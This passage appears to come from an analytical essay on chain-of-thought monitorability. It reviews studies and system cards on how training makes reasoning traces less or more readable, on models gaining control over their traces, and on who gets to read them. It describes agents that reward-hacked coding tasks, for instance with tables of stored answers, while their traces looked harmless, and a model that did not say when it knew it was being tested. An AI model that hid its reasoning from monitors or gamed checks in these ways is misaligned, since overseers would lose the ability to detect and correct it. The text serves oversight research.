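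Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is in words. The same distinction should matter in coding. If a model works out a new parser in its trace but ends with a table of stored answers, the contradiction is visible, as in the mathematics traces. A trace in which the model argues for the table because it is simple is more like the common-sense ones. OpenAI saw something similar in one of Astra's health evaluations, where a patient's stated opinion shifted the answers but the reasons in the traces looked independent of it.

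The probes can't fully replace readable text, because they need labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect, whereas a person reading a trace may notice a problem that nobody anticipated. They also did worse on a second set of common-sense questions, where the score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, barely above guessing, for SIM-CoT. The model was tiny, and the researchers had trained the behaviour into it. Relying on a hint takes no search, so the study doesn't show whether a monitor could recover the options a model considered and rejected while reasoning in vectors.

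### A record that training can change

Training a model affects what its reasoning trace contains but not what a scaffold logs, which a programmer decides. This is the main reason to be pessimistic about moving search into the trace, and it applies even if nobody intends to make traces less readable.

In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al.) used a language model to rate traces for legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contained everything needed to reach the answer). Traces from several frontier models scored highly on difficult benchmarks. The test measured how readable traces are by default and didn't cover models that try to avoid detection.

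Training can make traces less informative, either directly, for instance by rewarding shorter ones, or indirectly, through the rewards for answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that after strong training pressure against a monitor, agents still cheated but their reasoning looked harmless. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitors mostly failed to detect cheating that faulty rewards had encouraged. On coding tasks, they succeeded when the trace included a draft of the solution and failed when it had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases. A more capable monitor helped only when the trace contained relevant information.

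Training can also push the other way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the output that follows it more predictable. For a prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

> rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens and π is the probability the model assigns to the output. Take two traces, one that plans to rewrite the parser and one that plans to store the answers. If the patch with stored answers has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the bracket is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If both traces are too vague to affect the patch, the two terms are equal and the reward is 0.

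This makes the choice easier to predict from the trace, which brings the trace somewhat closer to a scaffold's log. In one experiment, training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces had lowered its readability score on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Even when a monitor can predict the patch perfectly from the trace, the reason given there can be false.

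The newest models give more cause for concern than those of 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to follow instructions about their traces, such as avoiding certain words, and that additional post-training reduced this control further. That was reassuring, because a model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't easily keep things out of it. By September, however, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. At that length, GPT-5.5 Thinking had managed it only 1.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning.

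Astra can also do much more than Sol without a reasoning trace. AISI estimated the length of competition mathematics problems that each model solves half the time in a single forward pass, and got 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the estimate is roughly right, a model can now make many more decisions like the one in the duration example without writing out its reasoning.

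OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces and that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubts that greater capability alone explains such a large drop in monitorability. It points out that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes a token and so raises its opaque serial depth. OpenAI considers the effect minimal, but outsiders can't check this without training a comparable model.

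OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied the causes more systematically. Models could do more without a trace if they predicted text better after pretraining or had certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over their traces. What a model can do without a trace and how well it controls its trace are both imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

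### What developers do with traces

OpenAI still depends on traces despite these results. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes trace monitoring as its "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training holds up in new situations, but writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Besides the two trends above, he cites the way models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.

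OpenAI monitors all internal and external tool use by Astra with a system that reads traces together with actions. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, wrote when Astra came out that such monitors still work reliably. But the system card reports a lower combined score for Astra than for Sol, and says that if later models decline similarly, OpenAI would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. The company is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations.

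Anthropic has published similar but less alarming observations. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model doesn't always say when it is aware of being tested, and that its reasoning text is "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said that it still avoided training on the model's chain of thought, although *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* mentions that the company has also trained on chains of thought by accident.

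### Who can read the traces

Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full traces, but for most leading commercial models only the developer can, and outside users get a summary or nothing. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hidden raw traces since o1-preview mainly because showing them to users would create pressure to train the model to make them look good, which would make them less informative. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the traces.

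Korbak and colleagues had seen the same dilemma. Showing traces to users would let them spot and report problems, but could also push developers to train the traces to look safe, so the paper doesn't recommend for or against it.

For outside monitors, summaries are a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In AISI's tests of Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. Reasoning text was also rare in the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined.

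Even official evaluators have had incomplete access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's traces on two of its three days of testing. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. According to Exame, OpenAI also temporarily asked AISI to process raw traces only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

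A scaffold's log belongs to whoever runs the scaffold. When search moves from the scaffold into a commercial model's trace, the developer holds the record of rejected options instead of the user. A company that needs to show why its coding agent chose one patch over another might keep running an external search, even if the search no longer raises the score. The log would contain every patch the agent proposed, but not the options it had already rejected in its hidden trace.
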